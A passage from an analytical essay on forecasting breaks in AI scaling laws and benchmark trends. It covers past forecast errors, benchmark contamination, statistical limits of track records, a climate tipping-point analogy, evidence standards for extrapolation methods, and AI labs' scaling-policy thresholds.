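| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
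| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

(Pimpale and colleagues give slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified in different parts of their paper. The actual RE-Bench score covers five of its seven tasks.)

The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high, and the others were much too low. The forecasts missed by 16 points on Cybench and about 22 points for simple agents, well above the backtest's error of 9.5 points. Some backtest periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts reached most of a year ahead. Nearly all the data also predated reasoning models.

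The change is clearest in the gap between simple and elaborate agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, while the best public agent solved 62%. Their forecast kept the gap at around 30 percentage points, but by early 2026 the actual gap was about 4. The comparison is rough because scores depend on the set-up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that upgrading its set-up in February 2026 improved results significantly.

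The survey did better overall, but its median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only slightly more accurate than assuming no further progress. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7% around the time of the survey, and a forecast of that score would have missed by 9 points, compared with 7 for the median forecaster.

After that, SWE-bench Verified became a poor target. On 1 September 2026 the best score was 97.0%, achieved by a simple agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Pimpale and colleagues had expected simple agents to reach 90% only in January 2028. But the score overstates skill. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That makes about 82 flawed problems, so a model with no inside knowledge should have scored no more than about 84%. A model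 that scores 97% must have passed at least 67 of the flawed problems. Epoch AI cites lower estimates, with flaws in 5% to 10% of all problems, but those would still limit such a model to between 90% and 95%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems, which means that it had seen them in training. A forecast of 90% for mid-2026 could therefore have come true partly because the answers had leaked.

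In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of predictions, spanning 18 months, with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world affairs) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

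In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's explanation for such misses is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In January 2026 Cotra similarly raised a time-horizon forecast only a little above the long-run trend.

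The recent trend was hard to identify, so following it would not necessarily have solved the problem. On the S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues use for benchmark scores, log(p/(1 − p)) rises in a straight line over time, where p is the score. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have drawn that line for FrontierMath through the latest score, 40.7%, and the score from a year earlier. But the score had jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so the forecaster could have started from either number. The line reaches about 89% in September 2026 if it starts from 2%, and about 54% if it starts from 24%.

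Some forecasts were right or too high. The 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

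The low forecasts are not fully independent failures, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of progress after 2024 would be too low on most of them. Much of Todd's list may come from the single mistake of expecting the faster pace to fade.

### How few forecasts tested a break

In nearly all the successes above, the curve continued as before. Far fewer forecasts named a break in advance, and several of those never got a fair test. Developers changed the recipe before anyone could check the predicted crossing of the 2020 scaling laws or the APPS threshold, and the date when human text runs out is still open. The plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted to the time horizon did not occur. Snell and colleagues located four breaks correctly, but in models that already existed. The forecasts of induction heads also did well, but they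 all concern one simple skill.

The loss forecasts give a rough idea of how rare breaks are on loss curves. The four forecasts in the first table together cover between nine and ten tenfold increases in compute without a break, and the GPT-4 forecast accounts for four of those increases. This is weaker evidence that breaks are rare than it seems, because if one curve in ten broke during each tenfold increase, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no breaks. That chance would fall to 5% if the rate were about 27%.

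Published forecasts are probably also more accurate than forecasts as a whole, since a company has little reason to publicise one that failed. Researchers also clean their data before fitting curves. Gadre and colleagues left out a band of small models whose losses were below the trend. Those losses were probably lower because the models had trained for more steps than neighbouring ones. Leaving them out was sensible, but a forecaster who kept them would have started from a curve that already had a kink.

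## What can be tested before the new regime is reached

A forecaster who predicts a break at 10^29 FLOP can't check the prediction until someone trains a model with roughly that much compute. Until then, the forecaster can only test the method on smaller scales, other systems or simulated data, and none of these tests can fully prove that the method will also work at 10^29 FLOP.

### Curves that agree on every data point

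Let f be a curve that fits all the data up to the largest observed scale, x_max. Let g equal f up to x_max and f + h beyond it, where h is any function that starts from zero at x_max. The two curves have the same value at every data point, so they fit equally well. More data from below x_max can't distinguish them either.

Assuming only that real curves are smooth excludes very little, because g need not have a kink. For example, let h = A·e^(−1/u), where u is the number of tenfold increases beyond x_max. The slope, curvature and all higher derivatives of g then match those of f at x_max, so g has no kink there. At u = 0.1, h is only 0.005% of A, but at u = 1 it is 37%.

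A smoothness assumption helps only if it includes a numerical limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope on log-log axes, with the floor subtracted, can change by at most 0.05 per tenfold increase, a straight-line extrapolation of the reducible loss can be wrong by about 6% after one tenfold increase, 26% after two and 68% after three. This is a usable forecast, but it assumes that no sharp break is coming, and the data can only show that the slope has changed slowly so far.

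### What engineers require of an extrapolation

Knowing why a curve has its shape can help justify a forecast beyond the data. Engineers often have to predict something that nobody has measured, such as how a new building will respond to a load. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue that agreement with existing data never justifies such a prediction by itself. They say the prediction should rest on theory that nobody doubts under the new conditions, and that less reliable formulas should be used only within the range where they have been tested. For example, engineers can use a formula for the behavior of steel in a new building if the strain in the steel stays within the range of laboratory tests.

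One demonstration of this uses a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper. The task is to predict the top speed of a weight of mass 5 from the recorded positions of weights of mass 1 and 2. Newton's second law is the reliable theory. The formula for the damper is unreliable because it assumes a constant strength, while the simulated damper weakens as it warms up.

The constant-strength formula gave a curve that looked close to the data, but given the known measurement error, several measurements had only about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring under it, so Oliver and colleagues rejected the model. They next let the damper's strength vary at random. This version fitted the data for mass 1 and also predicted the data for mass 2, which they had not used in the fit. They still would not extrapolate it to mass 5 without some idea of why the strength varied.

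Heat supplied the idea. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the damper's temperature, and with it its strength, should vary less. If so, an interval based on mass 1 would be too wide for mass 5, which is the safe direction. To check, they refitted the model to the data for mass 2, and the spread in the damper's strength fell from 0.041 to 0.023. Their prediction for mass 5 then covered the true value. The formula and the data were the same with and without the explanation, but only the explanation gave a reason to extrapolate. (One comparison between two masses is thin support, and they concede that many other effects could have spoiled the argument.)

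Scaling laws have little that corresponds to Newton's law. The main exceptions are arithmetic relationships, such as the one between per-token accuracy and whole-answer accuracy, which holds at any scale if the errors are independent. The fitted curve is the unreliable part, and every extrapolation uses it outside its tested range.

Oliver and colleagues also check whether a prediction depends on anything that barely affects the data. A forecast across a sharp break fails this check badly because the location and size of the break barely affect the earlier results, so the forecaster needs evidence from another source. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that even their full procedure can miss an effect nobody has thought of.

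### Tests on the curve itself

The simplest test is to hold out the largest scales. A forecaster fits a formula to models of up to 10^23 FLOP, for example, and predicts the known results at 10^24 and 10^25. Success shows that the regime lasted through the held-out scales, but not that it will continue beyond them. A curve with a sharp break at 2×10^25 would have passed this test, since the break would have changed the last result by only about 0.01%. A forecaster who tries ten formulas and keeps the one that does best on the held-out points has used those points for fitting, and needs new ones for a fair test.

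Moving the cutoff forward repeatedly gives several forecasts from one curve, as Pimpale and colleagues and Epoch AI did with trends over calendar time. The results show how errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, and how quickly a method's forecasts become accurate again after a break. But the average score can mislead. Suppose a curve covers six tenfold increases in scale, with a sharp break halfway through the fifth. The forecaster predicts one tenfold increase ahead from cutoffs at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times the smallest scale. Only the forecast from 10,000 spans the break. If that forecast fails and the other three succeed, a method that can't predict breaks still scores 75%. Relying on that score for the next forecast assumes that breaks will stay as rare as they were in the tested range, which can't be established from the test.

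A more direct test is to delete all data from a known break onwards and check whether the method can locate the break. The broken power law failed this test on four-digit addition, while the finetuning method of Snell and colleagues passed on four benchmarks. But a method may find a break only because it assumes one. The formula of Snell and colleagues always gives a loss at which the curve should bend, although a value below the loss floor would mean that the bend never comes. The tester should therefore cut off some unbroken curves in the same way and count the false breaks the method predicts. Even then, the next break may not resemble the known ones, all of which lie at scales that existing models have reached.

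### Tests on other systems

Small models take little compute to train, so a tester can train many that break and many that can't, like Howe's blocked runs, and count false alarms as well as successes. Such tests don't show whether a forecasting method that works on small models will also work on large ones, but researchers can test part of that step. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then improved them by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted how well a model would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. As in chess, longer pretraining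 led to faster improvement during reinforcement learning and better results after it.

This is good evidence that a pattern can carry over from one system to another. Forecasting a break also requires a number to carry over, and that number could differ by orders of magnitude between chess and mathematics even if the pattern is identical. Most of Shen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs were too short to reveal the ceiling of an S-shaped curve, so they fitted only a straight line to the early part, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score.

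A forecaster who has a proposed mechanism for the break can test it by intervention. Someone who expects the loss to level off because developers run out of new text could train small models on various fractions of a dataset and see whether the levelling-off moves as predicted. Olsson and colleagues ran this kind of test when they shifted the formation of induction heads. Interventions can also expose a bad rule, as changing the learning rate did with Howe's fixed lead. An intervention can establish what causes the break in the system tested, but not that the same cause will matter first at a larger scale. If Hu and colleagues are right that a mechanism too weak to notice in small models can dominate in large ones, experiments on small models might test the wrong mechanism.

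With simulated data, the tester knows where any breaks are and can count every miss and false alarm, as Ho and colleagues did with their artificial histories. But the tester also has to choose the noise and the shape of the break, and nobody can show in advance that real curves behave like the simulated ones, so a method's failure on simulated data is more informative than its success. The broken power law could not locate a sharp break in noiseless data generated from its own formula, and there is no reason to expect it to do better on real data.

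### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about a still unresolved forecast that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water northwards, will collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that this would happen around the middle of this century if emissions stayed on their current course. beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gives the range as 2025 to 2095.

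Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so their fluctuations become larger and last longer. The forecast relies on this pattern. The Ditlevsens fitted a simple model of such a system to past sea-surface temperatures, assumed that the pressure on the current increases linearly over time, and calculated when it would reach the critical value.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method and two others on simulated data. On 10,000 series from a system with no tipping point, the Ditlevsens' method gave a collapse date every time, and the other two did so in about three-quarters and half of cases. On series that did approach a tipping point and met all the assumptions, the Ditlevsens' method was the best of the three. But its dates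 were too early if successive disturbances became more alike, and too late if measurement errors shrank over the years, as they have in real records.

The real data added more uncertainty. According to the World Climate Research Programme, scientists have monitored the current's strength continuously only since 2004, so longer records have to use a stand-in, such as temperature in one part of the ocean. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to different temperature datasets, the date moved from the 2000s to the 3000s. With a different stand-in as well, it could fall after 4700. Allowing for these uncertainties, they put the range at 2050 to infinity.

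A good fit did not ensure an accurate forecast. The Ditlevsens' model fitted data from a slightly different simulated ocean about as well as it fitted the real temperatures, but its dates for the simulated collapse were systematically too early.

Ben-Yami and colleagues think the evidence that the current has become less stable is sounder than the evidence for a collapse date, because detecting a loss of stability takes fewer assumptions. They don't conclude that the current is safe. Nobody can yet say that the forecast of a collapse around 2050 is wrong, though the Ditlevsens found two coding errors in their estimation and published updated code in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024).

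Forecasts of AI progress have the same weak points. Benchmark scores are a stand-in for ability, evaluators sometimes revise them, and compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Anyone with a method for dating breaks could copy the simplest of these tests by running the method on curves without a break and counting how often it still gives a date.

### How little an unbroken record rules out

A forecaster can estimate an upper limit on how often breaks occur without knowing what causes them. Suppose that a curve has run through five tenfold increases in compute without a break, and that breaks occur at random at a constant rate of r per tenfold increase. The chance of seeing none in five is e^(−5r). This falls to 5% when r is ln(20)/5, so the data do not exclude rates up to about 0.6 at the usual 95% level. At a rate of 0.6, the chance of at least one break in the next tenfold increase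 is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%.

| Tenfold increases without a break | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of a break in the next one, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1% |

The 45% is the highest chance consistent with the record, and the best estimate is much lower. Someone who initially thought all rates equally plausible would now put the chance of a break at one in six. That is still a considerable risk for a developer about to spend billions on the next tenfold increase in compute. Such an increase takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year.

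No published scaling curve spans anywhere near 30 tenfold increases, so to get the bound down to 10%, a forecaster has to pool many curves and assume that they share one rate. The assumption that the rate is constant along each curve is even more doubtful. A shortage of text, for example, is much more likely to cause a break when developers have used nearly all the available text than when they have used a thousandth of it. The forecaster also has to choose where to start counting without looking at the curve, because a count that starts just after the last break will include no breaks.

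### Three ways to overstate the evidence

One mistake is to study only cases that broke. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that researchers on tipping points make an error similar to the prosecutor's fallacy when they test warning signs on historical collapses. In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction in a case where an expert had told the jury that a random person had less than a one-in-12-million chance of matching the culprit's description. A large city may still contain several people who match, so the chance that a person who matches is innocent can be much higher.

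They simulated animal populations in constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards collapse. In 266 runs the population still collapsed by chance. Shortly before collapsing, these populations tended to show larger and longer-lasting fluctuations than those in randomly chosen runs. The Ditlevsens relied on these same signs. When a population crosses the threshold by chance, it has usually just had a quick series of losses, which looks like a warning. Someone who studied only the collapses would wrongly conclude that the signs had detected a growing danger.

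The same thing can happen to a researcher who collects well-known emergent abilities and searches earlier models for hints of them. Boettiger and Hastings recommend running many copies of an experiment and keeping them all, which is practical with small models. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point also helped, and gave no false alarm in any of the 266 collapses, though they don't regard it as immune to the problem. No general-purpose warning sign can replace knowledge of the system. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signs and never tip. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that some sudden transitions may come without warning signs.

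Later knowledge can also leak into a backtest. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the tester already has the answer in 2025 can deduce that it is "no". At least 10% of the questions in one published test set were easy to answer this way. A backtest that uses only skills AI has since acquired has the same flaw. The break has come in every case, so a method that always predicts an early break will do well.

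Revised data are another leak. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original figures. METR's January 2026 revision similarly changed its estimates for models it had already tested, so a backtest that places the forecaster in late 2025 should use the older figures. The analyst's own memory is harder to deal with, since anyone who now chooses a formula for a backtest from August 2024 knows that progress sped up soon afterwards. Publishing a forecast before the results exist avoids all of these leaks.

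The third error is to count many points on one curve as many tests. A training run with 50 checkpoints has only one recipe and one random seed, so if the forecast is wrong at one checkpoint, it is probably wrong at the next. When the errors at n points have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent tests. For 50 points, this is about 2 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9.

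Forecasts on different subjects can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone forecasting American politics two years ahead could assume that one candidate will win the presidency and answer every question accordingly. The forecaster would have an even chance of an excellent score, but that score would reflect one lucky guess. Similarly, forecasts made in August 2024 for ten AI benchmarks would have depended heavily on a single event, the arrival of reasoning models.

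### Does predicting data count for more than fitting them?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a debate, dating from the nineteenth century, about whether a theory deserves more credit for data it predicted than for data its author already had. William Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that it doesn't matter whether the data came before or after the theory, and that predictions seem special because people who make them usually have some other reason to believe the theory.

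Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or adjusting the theory until it follows the noise. They imagine two scientists. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie proposes hers after seeing all the data. If outsiders know both theories, they can often compare them with the Akaike criterion, which is the logarithm of the probability that a theory's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable constants. When they can, knowing that Penny predicted some of the data gives them no further reason to prefer her theory. If outsiders can't see the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's successful prediction is a reason to trust her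 theory more than Annie's.

On this view, a published formula with an open fitting procedure requires less support from successful predictions than a forecaster's private judgment does. But the Akaike criterion estimates accuracy on new data of the same kind as the old, not at larger scales. A power law with one break has three more constants than a plain one, so it has to make the data about 20 times as probable (e³) to score equally well. If the break lies well beyond x_max, both curves make the data equally probable, and the plain one scores three points better, just as it would if no break were coming.

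The philosopher Patrick Maher uses coin tosses to give another reason to value predictions. Someone who correctly calls 99 tosses in advance almost certainly has a reliable method, so it makes sense to trust their call for the hundredth, but there is no such reason to trust someone who only watched the 99 tosses. Marc Lange replied that this difference disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can then see the pattern. A scaling curve within one regime is like the alternating tosses, and a forecaster who extends the visible trend may do about as well as one with a long record. No visible pattern shows where the next sharp break will come, so a forecaster who claims to know needs a record of breaks called in advance.

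## Standards of evidence for an extrapolation method

A record of successful forecasts means little if the forecaster could hardly have been wrong, or if nobody can see the failures. Nine standards would have exposed most past errors in forecasting scaling curves. Many of these standards come from Howe, who developed them while testing alarms for induction heads and grokking in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

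1. Publish the forecast with a date, and fix every constant, before the result exists. Otherwise the forecaster can fit the method to the outcome without even meaning to. One of Howe's signals seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, then failed on new runs once Howe had frozen the rule.
2. Define the event in absolute terms. Howe at first counted a skill as present when a run reached half of its own highest score. In one series of Pythia checkpoints, a single odd result late in training raised the maximum and so spoiled the definition.
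3. Score the method only on points past the break, predicted from data before it. The broken power law often won at continuing a curve that had already turned, but on four-digit addition it needed data from 1.7 times the scale of the break.
4. Compare the method with two simple baselines. One extends the present trend and assumes no break. (Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, and calls the result a naive forecast.) The other gives every curve the same chance of breaking in each tenfold increase. Dong's induction forecasts beat forecasts from randomly chosen heads, but a constant guess would have been much harder to beat.
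5. State the lead. A rule based on training loss ranked Howe's runs as well as the precursor did, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.
6. Measure false alarms on curves that do not break. The Ditlevsens' method gave a collapse date for all 10,000 simulated series that had no tipping point. A handful of such cases is the minimum, and Howe now requires five for tuning and five for testing, after a threshold tuned on a single one turned out to be meaningless.
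7. Give intervals, and check how often they contain the truth. The finetuning method's central forecasts were good, but its 90% intervals missed two bends out of four.
8. Test the method under a changed recipe. Howe's fixed lead of about 975 steps survived two new settings and would have failed badly at half the learning rate.
9. Report every attempt. If a researcher tries 20 worthless signals and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one passes 64% of the time. Howe lists 11 failures, including four that met conditions set in advance for giving up a claim. OpenAI, by contrast, plotted only one of its six groups of HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4.

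### Why a good fit is not enough

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, who assembled the benchmark that Caballero and colleagues used, argued in 2022 that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error at larger scales, not by how closely it fits the data behind it. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show how far apart the two can be. They propose the formula

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

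which has one more constant than the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and reduces to it when k is 1. They fitted both to the same grid of small models. Inside the grid, the older formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in loss and had a typical error of 0.8%. On three runs much larger than any in the fit, its error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula.

An average over many forecasts can also hide a failure. In another test, Videau and colleagues predicted the 112 most expensive runs in a public collection from the cheaper ones. The older formula's average error was 2.3%, but the error was 1.5% for models trained on little text for their size, 1.9% for those trained on a great deal, and 3.5% for those in between, with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. An ordinary compute-optimal run would fall in that last group. Forecasters of breaks should likewise report errors before and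 after the break separately, because the many easy points before it can hide large errors on the few that matter.

The same test shows the value of a simple baseline. In the middle group, a plain power law fitted separately to each ratio of tokens to parameters had an error of 0.77%, slightly lower than the new formula's 0.88%. The new formula is still more useful for choosing the ratio, because each plain power law is fitted at a fixed ratio.

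A formula can also do worse when people other than its inventors test it. In its inventors' tests, the nine-constant Farseer formula had about a fifth of the older formula's error. When Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas and predicted seven large runs from the same collection, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.43% and 2.46%, though Farseer did clearly better on the 112 high-compute runs. The team tried several fitting programs, including the inventors' own, and suspect that so many constants are hard to fit.

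Other researchers often could not repeat a published fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided the analysis code, and 17 provided scores or trained models. Most did not report any meaningful test of their law, and those that did mainly checked it on models a few orders of magnitude larger.

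The survey's checklist for future papers has four parts:

- the formula, and what it assumes about how its variables interact
- the number and sizes of the models, their data and training settings, and how the researchers counted parameters and compute
- the checkpoints and test data behind each point, and any smoothing or interpolation
- the fitting program, its starting values, any points left out, and how the researchers checked the result

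How a scaling law is fitted can change the conclusion. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer trained models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they refitted the law without the models above about 100 million parameters, the recommended balance between text and model size changed greatly. When they tried the joint formula for model size and data from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, the best amount of training data repeatedly came out as a single data point. The checklist would let an outsider catch such problems, but it is meant for scaling laws in general and does not cover lead or false alarms.

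### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For probabilities, the Brier score has this property. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who believes that the probability is q but states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

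which is lowest when p equals q.

Suppose one curve in a group of ten breaks during the next tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who gives every curve a 0% chance of breaking is right about nine of the ten and has an average score of 0.100. One who gives every curve 10% scores 0.090. A third gives 50% to three curves, including the one that breaks, and 0% to the rest. This forecaster scores 0.075, the best of the three, and is the only one who gave different curves different chances. The result could still be luck, since three curves picked at random would include the one that breaks 30% of the time.

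For intervals, a common proper rule is

score = width + (2/α)·(distance from the interval to the truth)

where α is the stated chance of a miss and the distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. With a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so missing by a given distance costs as much as making the interval 20 times that distance wider. The table applies this rule to the finetuning forecasts of Snell and colleagues, in nats.

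| Test | Width of 90% interval | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 |
| CoLA | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.672 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.062 | 0 | 0.062 |

The average is 0.297. If Snell and colleagues had instead stated each central forecast plus or minus 0.1 nats, their own margin for success, all four intervals would have contained the true value and each would have scored 0.200. Four cases are too few to establish which kind of interval is better, but they suggest that the published ones were too narrow. Counting only how many intervals contain the true value would be a poor substitute for this rule, because an interval from zero to infinity always contains it.

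### What a small sample proves

If a method's intervals contain the truth with probability p, the chance that n independent intervals all do so is p^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest coverage that a perfect record leaves plausible:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 correct intervals out of 15, this lower limit is 82%. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. The table applies this reasoning to Howe's results.

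| Result | What it supports (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 15 of 15 intervals correct, only the seed changed | Coverage above 82% |
| 10 of 10, wider model and less repetition | Coverage above 74% |
| 9 of 10, different artificial language | Coverage above 61% |
| 5 of 5, different learning rate | Coverage above 55% |
| No false alarms in 33 blocked runs | False-alarm rate below 9% |

All four interval results are compatible with the intended 90% coverage, but none comes close to proving it. The finetuning results are even weaker evidence, since two correct intervals out of four are compatible with any coverage between about 10% and 90%.

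To show coverage above 90% with a perfect record, a forecaster would need 29 correct intervals out of 29. A forecaster whose intervals have 90% coverage would manage that only 5% of the time, so this requirement would reject nearly every well-calibrated forecaster. It makes more sense to require a longer record in which about 10% of the intervals miss. With 90 correct out of 100, the true coverage is probably between 84% and 94%.

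The limit on false alarms applies only to the alarm that combines two signals. An alarm based on the previous-token head alone went off falsely in every blocked run of the trap language. Even with the combined alarm, a developer who watched for 100 skills, each with a false-alarm rate just under 9%, could average nearly nine false alarms per training run. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 blocked runs with no false alarms. That is feasible with tiny models, since Howe trained all of these on one consumer graphics card, but not with large ones.

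These calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the case the forecaster wants to predict. Fifteen runs that differ only in their random seed are good evidence about a sixteenth such run but weak evidence about a model with a different architecture.

### Five methods against the list

The table applies eight of the standards to the main methods for forecasting or detecting breaks. It leaves out the standard that researchers report every attempt, because outsiders can't count attempts that a researcher never mentioned.

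| Standard | Broken power law | Finetuning | Precursors | Slope-change detection | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, dated forecast | No | One (APPS), never tested | Frozen for three tests | No | Published February 2026 |
| Absolute event | Break is a fitted constant | Bend within 0.1 nats | Yes | Slope must double | No test for a "breakthrough" |
| Past the break from data before it | Failed on addition | Yes, four tasks | Yes, one skill | No | Tried, and failed |
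| Simple baselines | Other formulas | Variants of itself | Loss rule and a constant | One straight line | An exponential |
| Lead | None for a sharp break | Up to 4.3× compute | About 16% of the steps to the skill | None; two to three months late at best | About five months |
| False alarms | Not measured | Not measured | 0 of 33 for the combined alarm | 38% on average | The one forecast was false |
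| Intervals | Not tested | 2 of 4 correct | 39 of 40 correct | Not tested | Not tested |
| Changed recipe | Not for a break | Only after refitting | Yes, with a proportional lead | Recipes vary throughout | Recipes vary throughout |

Precursors do best by a wide margin, but only for induction heads in small models. The 39 correct intervals come from two rules, one with a fixed lead and one with a proportional lead, so they are not quite a single track record.

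Finetuning is the most promising method for ordinary benchmarks, and the largest gap in the evidence for it would take fairly little work to fill. A researcher could apply it to tasks on which models with several times the compute still scored at chance, and count how often it wrongly predicts a bend within that range. Until someone measures this false-alarm rate, a forecast of an early bend is hard to interpret.

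Slope-change detection has a high false-alarm rate, though Ho and colleagues did measure that rate. The date it gives for a break also depends on the data series. Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration to April on its own index, where progress sped up by 90%, and to October on METR's time horizon, where it sped up by 40%. A forecaster who has to say what caused the break would look for a different invention depending on which date they used. The broken power law and the logistic curve remain useful for describing data, but neither has yet produced a correct forecast of a sharp break.

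### Decisions that cannot wait

A company about to train a model can't wait until a forecasting method has a long track record, but it doesn't need an accurate forecast to justify a cheap precaution. If a safety test costs a hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth running whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. No scaling curve is nearly long enough to rule out a break rate of 1% per tenfold increase in scale.

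Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a precaution of this kind. It committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The rule doesn't require anyone to know where the next break lies, but it is safe only if a model can't go from clearly harmless to dangerous within one fourfold step. If one curve in ten breaks in each tenfold increase in compute, about 6% of fourfold steps contain a break. That share rises to 30% at the highest break rate compatible with five unbroken tenfold increases.

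Even without a sharp break, a tester who doesn't know the curve could easily be surprised by the next result. On the smooth power law that fits GPT-3's three-digit addition, accuracy rises from 8% to about 42% when the model becomes four times as large and the amount of text stays the same. Fourfold steps in compute are also long within a single run, since the last one covers three-quarters of the run's compute.

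Raw compute has become a poor guide to where the frontier is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The earlier projection for the largest runs of 2026 was about 6×10^27 FLOP, at least 60 times as much. A rule that triggered a test only at a much higher level of raw compute would have missed these models. Adjusting for better training methods helps, but the company then has to estimate how much better the methods are.

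Later versions of Anthropic's policy put more weight on the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's April 2026 version sets the threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. OpenAI's threshold refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

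Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger of five times the trend for at least three months as a minimum that all three companies could accept. They measure progress with a capability index and compare it with a fixed past period, because a moving baseline would rise with the acceleration it was supposed to detect. They applied the rule to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026, a little over four months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 in the baseline period. This was 2.66 times the trend, so the model did not trigger the rule.

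This ratio depends on four scores that Anterola and colleagues read from a chart or document. If each score has a random error of 2 points, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.7, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why it is below five. The ratio is above Anthropic's factor of two, but it covers four months instead of a year.

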